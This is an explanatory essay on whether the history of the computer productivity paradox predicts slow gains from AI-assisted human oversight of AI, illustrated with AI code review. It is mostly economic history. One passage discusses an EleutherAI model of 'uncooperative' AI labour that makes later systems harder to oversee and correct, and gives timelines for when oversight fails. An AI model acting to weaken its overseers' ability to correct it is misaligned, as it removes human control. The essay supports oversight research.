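# What the computer productivity paradox predicts about AI-augmented human oversight

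## The computer productivity paradox and the question of AI-assisted oversight

The computer productivity paradox, or Solow paradox, is that measured productivity grew slowly from the 1970s to the mid-1990s even though firms were buying computers in large quantities. In the United States, output per hour of work grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2 percent a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Economists usually explain the delay in productivity gains by the costly changes firms had to make to use the machines, gaps in the statistics and slow adoption. All three could plausibly recur with artificial intelligence. A similar delay could therefore affect safety as well as growth if people rely on AI to help them supervise other AI systems.

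The paradox owes its name to Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who reviewed Stephen Cohen and John Zysman's *Manufacturing Matters* for the *New York Times* in July 1987. Cohen and Zysman argued that programmable automation was a revolution in manufacturing and that American industry had failed to exploit it. They added that they did not need to show any break in productivity growth, because a break would depend on how effectively firms used the technology. In his review, *We'd Better Watch Out* (1987), Solow called this a cop-out. He replied that everyone felt a technological revolution had happened, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including Japan, and he wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

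Solow's remark is narrower than its fame suggests. He was pointing to a coincidence in national totals to embarrass people who announced a revolution and then declined to test for it. He did not call computers useless or predict that the gains would turn up later. Other economists supplied the idea of a delay, and many of them came to prefer an explanation close to the defence Solow had brushed aside, that results depend on how firms use the technology.

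Productivity is output per unit of input, and labour productivity is output per hour worked. A bakery that makes 200 loaves in ten hours of work has a labour productivity of 20 loaves an hour. If the owner buys a second oven and the figure rises to 25, some of the rise comes from the extra capital. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. It rises only if the bakery gets more bread than the extra oven accounts for, say because the bakers have reorganised their shifts. American TFP growth slowed too, from 2.2 percent a year to 0.3 percent for 1979 to 1994.

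Computing is also a general purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the other standard example. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) puts AI in the same class and notes that after electricity and information technology arrived, growth was slower than in the decades just before. With electricity, factories had to replace their motors, change their layouts and retrain their workers before they gained much from it.

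### Overseers and their assistants

Human oversight means that people examine what an AI system does and can correct or stop it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the process and exercise informed control over it. Someone who reads all the work but cannot change it falls short of this definition, as does someone who approves work without understanding it.

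In AI-assisted oversight, a person oversees one AI system with help from another, which supplies evidence, critiques, ratings or a choice of cases to examine. For example, an AI agent fixes a bug in a company's billing software and submits the fix as a pull request, a proposed change to shared code. A human reviewer must decide whether to accept the change, which covers sixty lines across three files. A second model has already read it and left two comments. The first is a criticism of a variable name. The second is a warning that a different part of the program calls the altered function and will now round amounts differently. The reviewer checks the warning against the code, finds that it is right, and sends the change back.

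The last item in that definition, the choice of cases, works differently from the rest. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of "amplified oversight", distinguishes assistance from routing. Assistance gives the human something to read, such as a critique. With routing, the AI's verdict stands when its confidence is high, and people judge the other cases. Under routing, the reviewer in the billing example would never see the changes that the second model rated plainly safe.

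Companies already use AI to help people review code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes an automated reviewer that the company runs on nearly every pull request, leaving approval to a human. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent, but this figure only counts comments and comes from the product's own developer. To know whether the reviewer improves oversight, one would want the catch rate (the share of faulty outputs that the overseer flags) and the false alarm rate (the share of sound outputs that the overseer wrongly flags). OpenAI reviews all its internal pull requests with a similar system. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about that system, Trębacz reports mostly favourable reactions from developers, along with a new risk of over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when one's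 own judgment or a check would have shown it wrong.

### From computers to overseers

An argument from the history of computing to the prospects of assisted overseers needs four premises.

1. Computers raised measured productivity only after a long delay.
2. The delay came chiefly from complementary investments (spending on training, redesigned work, data or organisation without which a new technology yields little), from measurement error and from slow adoption.
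3. AI help for overseers faces the same three obstacles.
4. Nothing about AI shortens the delay enough to matter.

If all four hold, AI assistance will be slow to make people better at overseeing AI systems.

Nobody appears to have published this argument in full. Its parts come from separate literatures: economic history and growth accounting (the delay and its causes), research on human-AI teams (the obstacles overseers face), and forecasting (the claim about speed). Some recent work comes close. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, draws the parallel with Solow for AI and output in general, noting that studies of particular tasks show gains that have yet to appear clearly in the aggregate data. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had called in June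 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. The company approached that target only in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent on first using AI and reached roughly 1.5 times its earlier level only as use accumulated, a pattern that He and colleagues compare to the productivity paradox. However, these gains were in writing code, and their findings on the people reviewing it are much less favorable.

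*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) comes closest, because it attributes the delay in AI's measured benefits partly to missing infrastructure for verification. But it argues that weak checking holds back the economic gains, whereas in the four premises, the slow arrival of economic gains from computers is a reason to expect checking to improve slowly.

Each premise is open to dispute. Premise 1 assumes that the productivity gains eventually came. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, studied American manufacturing outside the industries that make computers and found that heavier investors in information technology had gained no net productivity advantage between 1980 and 2009. If their finding is right and also holds outside manufacturing, which their data don't cover, the gains had still not arrived by 2009, and the precedent is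 worse for assisted overseers than premise 1 implies.

The list of causes in premise 2 leaves out some serious candidates. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, assesses seven positions. One is that computers made up too small a share of the capital stock to affect national totals. Code review doesn't have this problem because one can measure the reviewer directly, so if this position explains most of the paradox, we can infer little about code review from it. Another is that computers are less productive than people think. This applies easily to AI assistance, and would give a reason to doubt that it helps reviewers at all, even eventually.

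Premise 3 shifts from whole economies to a single kind of task, and the three obstacles do not apply equally well there. Complementary investment has an obvious counterpart, because reviewers need training in when to believe the second model and their employers need rules about which changes a person must read. Measurement error has one too, since an organisation rarely knows how many faults its overseers missed. Slow adoption seems a weaker obstacle. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests receiving automated review rose from about 19 to about 84 percent, and automated review overtook human review within months of the target's announcement. That company was unusually keen to adopt AI tools and set no limit on its spending on them, and a hospital or a ministry may well adopt them at a different pace. Still, the developers of frontier AI, whose oversight matters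 a good deal here, resemble that company more than they resemble a ministry.

The dispute over premise 4 is part of a larger one about how fast AI will spread. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, a project with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the reasons to expect slow adoption (regulatory approval, liability, the difficulty of changing organisations) and the main reply, which is that sufficiently capable systems could adapt themselves to a workplace and remove the obstacles to their own use. Current data do not settle the dispute. Adoption has been much faster than it was for electricity, and the lack of clear aggregate effects is as consistent with slow integration as with the early part of a rapid rise.

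### Uncounted gains and absent gains

When measured productivity stays flat after firms adopt a new technology, there may be a gain that the measure misses, or there may be no gain yet. Brynjolfsson (1993), in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, warned against confusing the two: "a shortfall of evidence is not necessarily evidence of a shortfall." Of the four explanations he reviewed, mismeasurement implies that gains exist but are uncounted, while lags from learning and adjustment imply that the gains will come later.

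If mismeasurement explained the whole paradox, then computers were helping all along, and their history would suggest only that improvement in assisted overseers will be hard to see, not that it will be slow. Complementary investments and slow adoption do support the forecast of slow improvement, because the benefit really is missing until firms retrain people and put the tools to use. Measurement error therefore does not fit well in premise 2, since any part of the delay it explains counts against that forecast.

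A flat figure in code review is just as ambiguous. Suppose two teams adopt the same assistant and neither sees a change in its number of incidents over the next six months. Reviewers on one team are catching faults that would have surfaced only after a year, while reviewers on the other have stopped reading the assistant's comments. The first team needs a better measure and the second needs training, but the incident count can't show which is which. A flat figure can also conceal a loss. At the company in the study by He and colleagues, the share of merged changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but the share of pull requests that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to about 21 percent. Perhaps the automated reviewers made up the difference. The reversal rate is too coarse to show whether they did, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because many defects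 don't lead to a reversal and the rate is a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain.

### Getting better and falling behind

Overseers can also improve in absolute terms and still fall behind the systems they oversee. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Better tools raise oversight capacity, here the amount of AI output that the available people can examine to a stated standard in a given time. The gap also depends on how much oversight is needed and whether anyone uses the capacity. A company may have able reviewers with excellent assistants and still skip the review to save time.

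Figures from the same company show that even a large improvement in review speed can be too small. Pull request volume grew 3.1-fold from its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. To give each change the same attention as before, every reviewer would have had to work about twice as fast. Suppose, for illustration, that AI assistance had made each reviewer 50 percent faster with no loss of care, which would be an impressive result in any experiment. Review capacity would have risen 2.25-fold, less than the 3.1-fold rise in volume. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the real shortfall would have been larger.

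*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a related problem in which a more capable AI does not make the human-AI team proportionally more capable, because people do not adjust their behaviour enough to realise the gain. Oversight can therefore fall behind either because the work outgrows the overseers or because the overseers get less than they could from a better assistant.

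Slow improvement in oversight does not guarantee a widening gap. Chan and colleagues point out that more capable systems might make fewer errors than people do, which would reduce the need for checking, and that AI systems leave far more detailed logs of their work than any human employee does. Evidence that overseers will improve slowly is therefore not enough to forecast that they will fall behind, which also requires evidence about volume, difficulty and error rates.

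### Why the timing matters

Plans for keeping AI safe often assume that human overseers are competent. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) observes that frameworks such as the European Union's AI Act rest on the premise that a human stays in control. That human keeps the necessary skill through practice, which AI is now taking over. Developers make similar assumptions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy, and faults its reliance on human oversight. The reviewers found that the argument did not specify what the oversight consisted of in practice, and that AI systems might produce more than people could realistically review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports that AI already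 writes more code than humans can thoroughly oversee, and offers automated review as part of the answer. If automated review takes fifteen years to work properly, a safety plan that needs it within two years cannot rely on it.

Lost time in oversight may also be hard to make up. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* treats oversight as a race in which people need cooperative AI systems to keep pace and lose those systems if they fall behind. The model tracks how much of the AI labour that builds new AI systems is uncooperative, meaning roughly that it makes later systems harder to oversee and correct. It measures time from the point when AI and human labour contribute equally to AI development. In the median failing run the uncooperative share passes 20 percent about 1.4 years later, and in the fastest failures after about five months. EleutherAI stress that the inputs are rough,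 and these dates assume that AI labour keeps growing exponentially. But they give a scale for "enough to matter" in premise 4. If the benefits of assistance arrived ten months after that starting point, they would be too late for the fastest failures but in time for the median one, and after a delay as long as the computer's they would be too late for both.

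## What computers did to productivity, in economies and in firms

According to premise 1, computers raised measured productivity only after a long delay. American national figures fit this fairly well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Changes in nonfarm business productivity, 1947-2008* (2009) shows slower productivity growth from the early 1970s to 1995 and faster growth afterwards.

The growth rates below come from several series that cover slightly different parts of the economy, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Triplett gives the rates before and after 1973, and *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) gives those for 1995 to 2015. The rate for 2007 to 2019 is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and the latest one is from Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), a news agency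 report on the bureau's November release.

| Period | Growth in output per hour (percent a year) |
|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 2.9 |
| 1973 to the mid-1990s | 1.1 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.2 |
| 2004–2015 | 1.3 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to September 2026 | 2.2 |

During the nine-year revival, output per hour grew about two percentage points a year faster than it had during the slowdown, which left it some 20 percent higher in 2004 than it would have been at the old rate. Growth then fell back nearly to that rate, although firms owned more and better computers than ever. If computers caused the revival, they raised the level of productivity once but did not permanently raise its growth rate. This is consistent with the argument about overseers, which requires only a date at which the benefit arrived. Growth has been faster since late 2019, but it is barely above the average of 2.1 percent since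 1947, and the period begins three years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about AI.

Computers probably did not cause the slowdown. It came abruptly and hit most industrialised countries, and Issues in Science and Technology lists other possible causes, including the energy crisis, the collapse of the Bretton Woods currency system and heavier regulation. The economist Zvi Griliches, whom Triplett quotes, called the slowdown "a problem, but not a computer problem." The narrower puzzle is why heavy spending on computers did not offset more of the fall.

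### Studies that found little or nothing

*Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox* (Attewell 1994) recounts that by 1983 the average information worker had as much high-tech capital as the average production worker had basic industrial capital. Stephen Roach, an economist at Morgan Stanley, had expected this equipment to make offices much more productive, but white-collar productivity in services grew by only 0.7 percent a year between 1982 and 1987. Roach calculated that it was no higher in 1987 than in the mid-1960s. Brynjolfsson cites another comparison, in which output per production worker rose by 16.9 percent between the mid-1970s and 1986 while output per information worker fell by 6.6 percent. Roach concluded that service firms had bought too much computing power.

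Brynjolfsson objected that output per information worker can fall because a computer works well. In his example, a program for planning deliveries lets a firm replace two truck drivers with one clerk. Suppose the firm starts with ten drivers and one clerk, ends with eight drivers and two clerks, and delivers 110 loads a day throughout. Output per employee rises from 10 loads to 11, and output per driver from 11 to 13.75, but output per clerk halves. Someone who looked only at the two groups separately, as Roach did, would see the clerks' productivity fall and the drivers' rise, but would miss the gain for the firm as a whole.

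That shows only what could have happened. Paul Osterman, whose work Attewell also reviews, came closer to measuring what did. Across 40 industries between 1972 and 1978, each 10 percent increase in an industry's stock of computers went with a 1.8 percent fall in clerical employment, after he allowed for changes in output and wages. Computers were therefore saving labour somewhere, but Osterman pooled manufacturing with services, so the saving may have occurred outside the sector that worried Roach. His measures also do not show whether the saving was worth the cost of the machines.

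Other economists estimated the return on computers directly. Gary Loveman used five years of data on 60 business units to estimate how much of the variation in their output each input accounted for. In almost every subsample, the contribution of information technology (IT) was about zero. Catherine Morrison and Ernst Berndt used government data on all of American manufacturing and found that an extra dollar of IT brought in about 80 cents. This is less damning than Loveman's result, because the equipment produced something and firms had merely bought too much of it. Morrison and Berndt's measure of IT also included photocopiers, communications equipment and scientific instruments, as well as computers.

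Anitesh Barua, Charles Kriebel and Tridas Mukhopadhyay reanalyzed Loveman's data, looking for effects on intermediate measures such as inventory turnover, product quality and capacity use. They found improvements on three of the five measures, but these were generally too small to affect return on assets or market share.

Attewell thought these results persuasive together because they came from different levels of the economy. The flat national trend might have been even worse without computers, but that would not explain why industries with a lot of IT tended to improve less than industries with little, or why firms that had invested heavily did no better than similar firms in the same industry. Attewell therefore proposed that an objection to the evidence at one level should count for little unless it also accounts for the evidence at the others. The best-known reply to the paradox does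 not meet this standard on its own.

### Too small to see

The arithmetic behind that reply starts with Brynjolfsson's estimate that the stock of IT in the early 1990s was about 10 percent of gross national product (GNP). If it earned 20 percent a year, it raised GNP by 2 percent (0.10 × 0.20). The country had taken about 30 years to accumulate that stock, so IT would have added an average of just under 0.07 percentage points a year to growth (he gives 0.06). Productivity growth had fallen by more than 1.7 points after 1973, about 25 times as much.

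National growth figures could not show whether IT was a good or bad investment. Brynjolfsson estimated that IT could have earned anywhere from minus 20 to plus 40 percent without changing annual growth by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Each white-collar worker had about $10,000 of IT, which at a 20 percent return would add $2,000 a year to output. That is small compared with the cost of employing the worker, around $100,000 a year in salary and overheads.

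The calculation spreads the gain evenly over 30 years, which understates it for the later years, when the stock of computers was much larger. Brynjolfsson recognized this, and in a paper published in December 1993 he predicted that if computers were productive, the effect would begin to show in GNP "in the near future". Productivity growth picked up from about 1995. This fits his prediction, which could have failed, but it does not prove that computers were responsible.

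Part of the delay in premise 1 was therefore the time it took to buy enough computers for a national gain to be visible. An investment can be profitable from its first year and still have no visible effect on GNP for twenty years. However, the small stock of computers cannot explain why Loveman found no productivity gain in individual business units.

### What larger samples of firms showed

Brynjolfsson sorted the remaining explanations into four groups: mismeasurement, lags, redistribution and mismanagement. Under the first two, computers may have large benefits that are uncounted or still to come. As evidence of lags, he cited his own study, in which the strongest effects on the organisation of firms came after two to three years, and a survey in which many executives expected to wait as long as five. Under redistribution, a firm that invests in computers takes profit from its rivals,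 and the economy as a whole gains nothing. Under mismanagement, computers do not benefit even the firm that buys them, and managers buy them anyway because they use outdated rules of thumb or let the savings turn into slack. These last two explanations are pessimistic because neither implies that large benefits are coming.

If firms manage computers badly, their returns on them should be poor, and firm data can test that. In *New Evidence on the Returns to Information Systems*, an early version of *Paradox Lost?*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1993) matched an annual survey of information systems managers at large American companies to the companies' accounts. This gave them 1,121 observations on 367 firms between 1987 and 1991. The firms' combined output was about $1.8 trillion in 1991.

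They assumed that a firm's output depends on its inputs according to a standard formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Q = A × C^a × K^b × S^c × L^d

Here Q is output, C is computer capital, K is other capital, S is spending on information systems staff, and L is other labour and expenses. A captures differences between industries and years. The exponent a is the percentage by which output rises when computer capital rises by 1 percent and everything else stays the same. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum, so regression can estimate the exponents. The return on computers is a multiplied by Q/C.

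A hypothetical example shows why the effect is so easy to miss. Suppose a is 0.01 and a firm has $1 billion of annual output and $12.5 million of computers. If it buys 10 percent more computers, for $1.25 million, its output rises by 0.1 percent, or $1 million a year. That is an 80 percent return on the purchase, but such a small change in the firm's total output is hard to notice.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimated that computer capital earned a gross return of 58 percent a year in manufacturing and 81 percent in manufacturing and services together. They rejected the hypotheses that computers added nothing and that computers earned no more than other capital. In their view, the paradox had disappeared by 1991, at least for the firms in their sample.

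They attributed the difference to newer and more plentiful data, since their models were essentially the ones earlier researchers had used. Loveman's 60 business units belonged to only 20 firms, and the data covered 1978 to 1982. The 95 percent confidence interval around his implied return extended past 300 percent, so although he failed to find a return, his data were compatible with a return of 81 percent. Much the same applies to the study by Barua and his colleagues, which relied on the same 20 firms. These early firm-level null results are therefore weak evidence either way about whether computers earned a good return around 1980.

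Industry data have a different defect, which helps explain Morrison and Berndt's 80-cent figure. They hide gains that one firm makes by taking business from another. Suppose a bank installs cash machines and wins customers from the bank across the street. The industry has spent more on computers but its total business has hardly changed, so computers look unproductive. Customers can now get money at midnight, but official output figures largely omit that benefit. Comparing the two banks would show the gain from the machines.

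There are good reasons not to take the 81 percent figure at face value. It is a gross return, so one has to subtract the value that computers lose as they age, which they lose quickly. If a machine lost 30 percent of its value each year, the net return would be about 51 percent. The survey went to large and leading companies, and returns on computers were highest in firms with high returns to shareholders. Successful firms may simply buy more computers. Brynjolfsson and Hitt also found that a dollar spent on information systems staff produced several times as much output as a dollar spent on other labour and expenses. It is hard to believe that the staff alone made this difference, which suggests that the regression also captured the effects of good management, or of spending on training and reorganisation that the accounts did not identify.

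Even with a generous discount, the results are hard to reconcile with mismanagement as a general explanation, although mismanagement can still explain particular projects. Triplett mentions a failed system at the Internal Revenue Service that cost over $3 billion, and a 1998 *Wall Street Journal* report that companies abandoned 42 percent of their IT projects before completion. Average returns can be high despite many failures if the successes are large enough. An older study of 138 medical supply wholesalers, which Brynjolfsson reviews, found this kind of spread, with heavy users of IT tending to perform either very well or very badly.

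Redistribution is harder to rule out. The bank with the cash machines would look more productive in firm data even if it had only taken customers from its neighbour and those customers had gained nothing. Some uses of computers probably work this way. Triplett cites research on stock markets which concluded that better information mostly affects who receives the gains from trading rather than increasing them. Testing whether redistribution explains the paradox more generally requires evidence on whole industries or the whole economy, where the gains and losses of rivals cancel out.

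### What growth accounting credited to computers

Growth accounting divides the growth of an economy among its inputs. In the version that Triplett sets out, the growth of output is the sum of four terms:

(computers' share × growth of computers) + (other capital's share × growth of other capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour) + TFP growth

Each share is the input's portion of total costs. If computers account for 1 percent of costs and firms' computing power grows by 20 percent a year, computers contribute 0.2 percentage points (0.01 × 20) to annual growth.

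Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel in 1994, and Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh in 1995, applied this method to the years of the paradox. Both teams estimated that computers contributed roughly 0.2 points a year. This is about three times Brynjolfsson's figure, partly because statisticians count a faster machine as a larger quantity of computer, so the quantity grows much faster than the spending. The contribution is still small because computers made up 2 percent or less of the capital stock. Including software and the people who use computers hardly changed Oliner and Sichel's estimate, while assuming that computers earned unusually high returns raised it to 0.3 or 0.4 points.

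Growth accounting can't show whether computers earned a normal return, because it assumes that they earned the same return as other equipment and then calculates how much growth that return implies. Attewell makes a similar complaint about Timothy Bresnahan's estimate that mainframes were worth at least 1.5 to 2 times what financial firms spent on them between 1958 and 1982. Bresnahan inferred this from the firms' willingness to buy. But if buying a new and complicated technology is a "jump in the dark", as Attewell puts it, then the purchases are evidence of what the buyers hoped for rather than what they got.

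Comparing industries partly gets around this. Issues in Science and Technology divides the private American economy into 34 sectors and picks out the eight that used computers most intensively. Before 1973, output per hour in the computer-heavy manufacturing sectors grew 2.8 percent a year, against 3.1 percent in the rest of manufacturing. Between 1990 and 1996, it grew 5.7 percent a year, against 2.6 percent. Outside manufacturing, growth in those years was almost the same in both groups, at 0.9 percent in the computer-heavy sectors and 0.8 percent in the others. That is disappointing, because three service sectors held more than three quarters of all computer capital, but output in services is hard to measure.

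Computer use was not related to TFP in any of these results. The most likely reason is that firms were substituting computers for workers and for other machines, which raises output per hour but not TFP. Whether computers had raised productivity by the mid-1990s therefore depends on the measure. Labour productivity had risen in the manufacturing sectors that used computers heavily, but the TFP gains were in making computers. Computer producers accounted for less than 3 percent of private output but a third of the economy's TFP growth in the 1980s.

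Triplett reviewed these estimates along with six other positions on the paradox and was not convinced that any of them resolved it. He accepted that computers were too small a share of capital to add much to growth, but pointed out that calculating an input's contribution does not explain the slowdown in TFP. He rejected the claim that official price indexes for computers fall too fast. He thought poor measurement of services would help explain the paradox, but probably not fully, and he doubted that the slow spread of electricity was much of a guide to computers. He found little beyond anecdote for or against the view that computers were less productive than people believed.

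His last possible explanation is that there never was a paradox, because people marvel at the number of new products while productivity growth is a rate. An economy with 100 products, ten of them new, needs eleven new ones the next year to keep the same growth rate, and after two decades it needs 62 a year. American grocery stores carried 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. More products were added in the second period, but the total only roughly doubled, after quadrupling in the first. Solow's review was about a revolution that everyone felt was happening, and on this view that feeling was a poor guide to the rate of change.

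Economists got different answers when they repeated these exercises with data from the late 1990s. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, found that labour productivity growth had risen by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the decade, and attributed around two thirds of the rise to the use of IT and the production of computers. They used the same framework that had produced their small estimate in 1994, but there was now more IT and it was growing faster. Stiroh (2002), in *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*, broke the revival down by industry and traced virtually all of it to the industries that either made IT or used it most intensively.

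Stiroh's result is the best evidence that redistribution was not the main source of firms' gains from IT. If firms had only been taking business from one another, the gains would have cancelled out within each industry, and the industries with the most IT would not have gained more than the others. One industry could still have gained at another's expense, but then national productivity should not have risen as it did.

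### Doubts about the revival

Robert Gordon (2000), in *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?*, argued that the revival was much narrower than it looked. He attributed some of it to the ordinary effect of a boom. The rest occurred in the manufacture of computers and other durable goods, about 12 percent of the economy. In the remaining 88 percent, which had bought most of the computers, he found no acceleration in the underlying productivity trend.

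If that is right, the country had become very good at making computers but had gained little from using them. That would be a discouraging precedent for AI-assisted overseers, who are users. A company can get better at building AI models while the people who review its code with them get no better at reviewing. But Gordon was writing near the peak of a boom, with only a few years of data. Productivity growth stayed high through the 2001 recession, when a temporary gain from the boom should have reversed. Stiroh, with a little more data, found the acceleration in heavy users of IT as well as in its producers. The narrow reading of the late 1990s, though reasonable, has therefore lost some support.

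The study of manufacturing by Acemoglu and his colleagues is a more lasting challenge, because it runs to 2009. After excluding computer makers, they found no net productivity advantage for industries that invested heavily in IT. When output per worker did rise faster in those industries, their output was falling relative to the rest of manufacturing, and productivity rose only because employment was falling even faster. That is odd, because one would expect a technology that cuts costs to let an industry lower its prices and sell more. Shrinking industries may have become more productive by closing their worst plants, with or without computers.

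This seems at odds with the figure of 5.7 percent for computer-heavy manufacturing in the early 1990s. Part of the explanation may be that computer makers are heavy users of computers, so any group of heavy users that includes them owes some of its lead to that one industry's extraordinary progress. I expect the lead would shrink a good deal without them.

This study shows that an industry can invest heavily in computers for three decades without a clear return, but it covers only manufacturing, so it cannot establish that computers failed in general.

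### How much of premise 1 survives

Premise 1 is roughly true of the American economy as a whole. The revival came about twenty years after the slowdown began, and IT accounts for a good part of the revival. But much of the delay was the time computers took to become a large enough part of the economy to affect its totals.

There is little evidence that individual firms experienced a delay on that scale. Returns were already high in the first large sample, which begins in 1987, and earlier samples were too small to show whether they had been lower before. Over the five years of the survey, Brynjolfsson and Hitt found little change in returns from year to year, and if anything weak signs of a decline. Returns should have risen if firms had still been learning to use their computers. The only direct estimate of a lag in this early literature is the two to three years that Brynjolfsson reported.

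A team of code reviewers with an AI assistant is more like one of those firms than like the American economy. Its employer can compare assisted with unassisted reviewers without waiting for the effect to appear in national statistics. The better precedent is therefore a delay of a few years rather than twenty, unless the high returns in firms came only after long and expensive preparation that the surveys did not record. If the manufacturing results are any guide, there is also a real possibility that some users will never see a gain.

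## Complementary investments and the productivity J-curve

The survey that found high returns on computers in large firms left out the cost of preparation, such as the time managers spent redesigning jobs and the output lost while workers learned new routines. Suppose a firm spent $1 million on computers and $9 million on preparation, and produced an extra $810,000 a year. That is an 81 percent return on the computers but only about 8 percent on the full $10 million. If most firms were like this one, computers, the precedent for AI-assisted oversight, took more time and money to pay off than the raw returns suggest.

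### Changes that pay only together

Two changes are complements if each raises the return to the other. Let f(m, p) be a factory's output, where m is 1 if the factory has new machines and 0 if it has old ones, and p is 1 if it has new working practices and 0 if it has old ones. The machines and the practices are complements if

f(1,1) − f(1,0) > f(0,1) − f(0,0)

The left side is what the new practices add in a factory with new machines, and the right side is what they add in a factory with old ones. Swapping the two middle terms gives the same condition for the machines, which must add more under the new practices than under the old. Some invented figures for weekly output show how awkward this can be for a manager:

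| | Old practices | New practices |
|---|---|---|
| Old machines | 100 | 90 |
| New machines | 95 | 130 |

New machines alone lower output by 5, and new practices alone lower it by 10, but together they raise it by 30, so a manager who tried one change at a time would reject both.

An ordinary training cost works differently. Suppose new machines raise output from 100 to 115, whatever work practices the firm uses, once the workers have taken a course that costs 10 units of output. If the firm trains half the workers, it gets roughly half the gain. With complements, a half-finished change can be worse than no change, so a firm can get stuck even when everyone is willing to learn. Brynjolfsson and Hitt suggest in *Beyond Computation* that this may be why so many large computer projects fail.

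### MacroMed

Their main example is MacroMed, a pseudonym for a large manufacturer of medical products. The company wanted to offer more variety, so it invested heavily in computer-controlled machines that could switch easily between products. It also knew that machines would not be enough. Its vision statement set out the principles of the old factory and the new one, including these:

| Old factory | New factory |
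|---|---|
| Large inventories | Low inventories |
| Pay depends on the amount produced | All operators earn the same flat rate |
| Keep the line running whatever happens | Stop the line if it is not running at speed |
| Quality staff inspect the finished product | Operators are responsible for quality |
| Salaried staff decide and hourly workers carry out | All employees contribute ideas |
| Six layers of management | Three or four layers |

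The new system fell well short of management's expectations. The company investigated and found that line workers had kept many of their old habits, because the new machines were flexible enough to be run much like the old ones. The workers weren't resisting the change. One well-meaning worker still believed in switching products as rarely as possible, because every switch halted production. This had made sense with the old equipment, but on the new machines it wasted the flexibility the company had paid for and left piles of half-finished goods.

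MacroMed's management eventually put the new equipment in a new plant, with a handpicked group of young employees who knew little of the old practices. Productivity improved so much that management ordered the windows painted black to stop competitors from looking in. Competitors could have bought similar machines, but they would still have had to work out how to use them. *The Matrix of Change*, by Brynjolfsson and two co-authors, reports that MacroMed cut waste, employed fewer people, responded faster to customers and stopped losing market share.

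The cause of the success is hard to identify. The new plant had different habits, but its workers were also handpicked and may simply have been better. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors were presenting a planning method that MacroMed had used, so they had a reason to choose a case that ended well. The earlier failure is more informative. The company had the machines, a written plan and a new pay system that no longer rewarded long production runs, but the workers kept making them.

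### Evidence from many firms

Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt surveyed about 400 large firms on how they organised work. Firms with more IT gave more authority to individuals and teams, had more skilled and educated workers, and screened applicants more carefully for education and training. These practices also tended to occur together. One would expect this if the practices were complements, but also if some managers were more willing than others to try new ideas.

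Performance data help to separate these explanations. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitt, firms in the top half for both IT and decentralisation were on average 5 percent more productive than firms in the top half for only one of them. This gap doesn't establish complementarity on its own, because firms with both would lead firms with only one by about the same margin if IT and decentralisation each raised productivity by 5 percent independently. The output elasticity of IT (the exponent on computers in a production function) is more direct evidence. It was 13 percent higher in the more decentralised firms than in the median firm, so a given percentage increase in IT went with a larger percentage increase in output where workers had more authority, as the definition of complementarity requires. The difference is modest, though, and falls far short of the reversal at MacroMed.

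In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found that American multinationals in Europe got more productivity from IT than other multinationals there, especially in the industries behind the American productivity revival of the late 1990s. European establishments also got more productivity from their IT after American multinationals took them over, but not after takeovers by other multinationals. Bloom and his co-authors attributed most of the advantage to how American firms hired, promoted, rewarded and dismissed people.

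This is probably the best evidence that organisation matters, because the establishments could buy the same computers and operated under the same national rules. American buyers may have been better at spotting establishments that were about to improve, but it is not obvious why that skill would affect the return on IT in particular.

### Why the gains grew over seven years

The most useful evidence on how long the reorganisation took comes from *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003), which followed 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. It compared the growth of each firm's computer capital with its productivity growth, first over one year and then over longer periods. Over one year, computers contributed about as much as one would expect from an investment earning a normal return, but over five to seven years they contributed up to five times as much.

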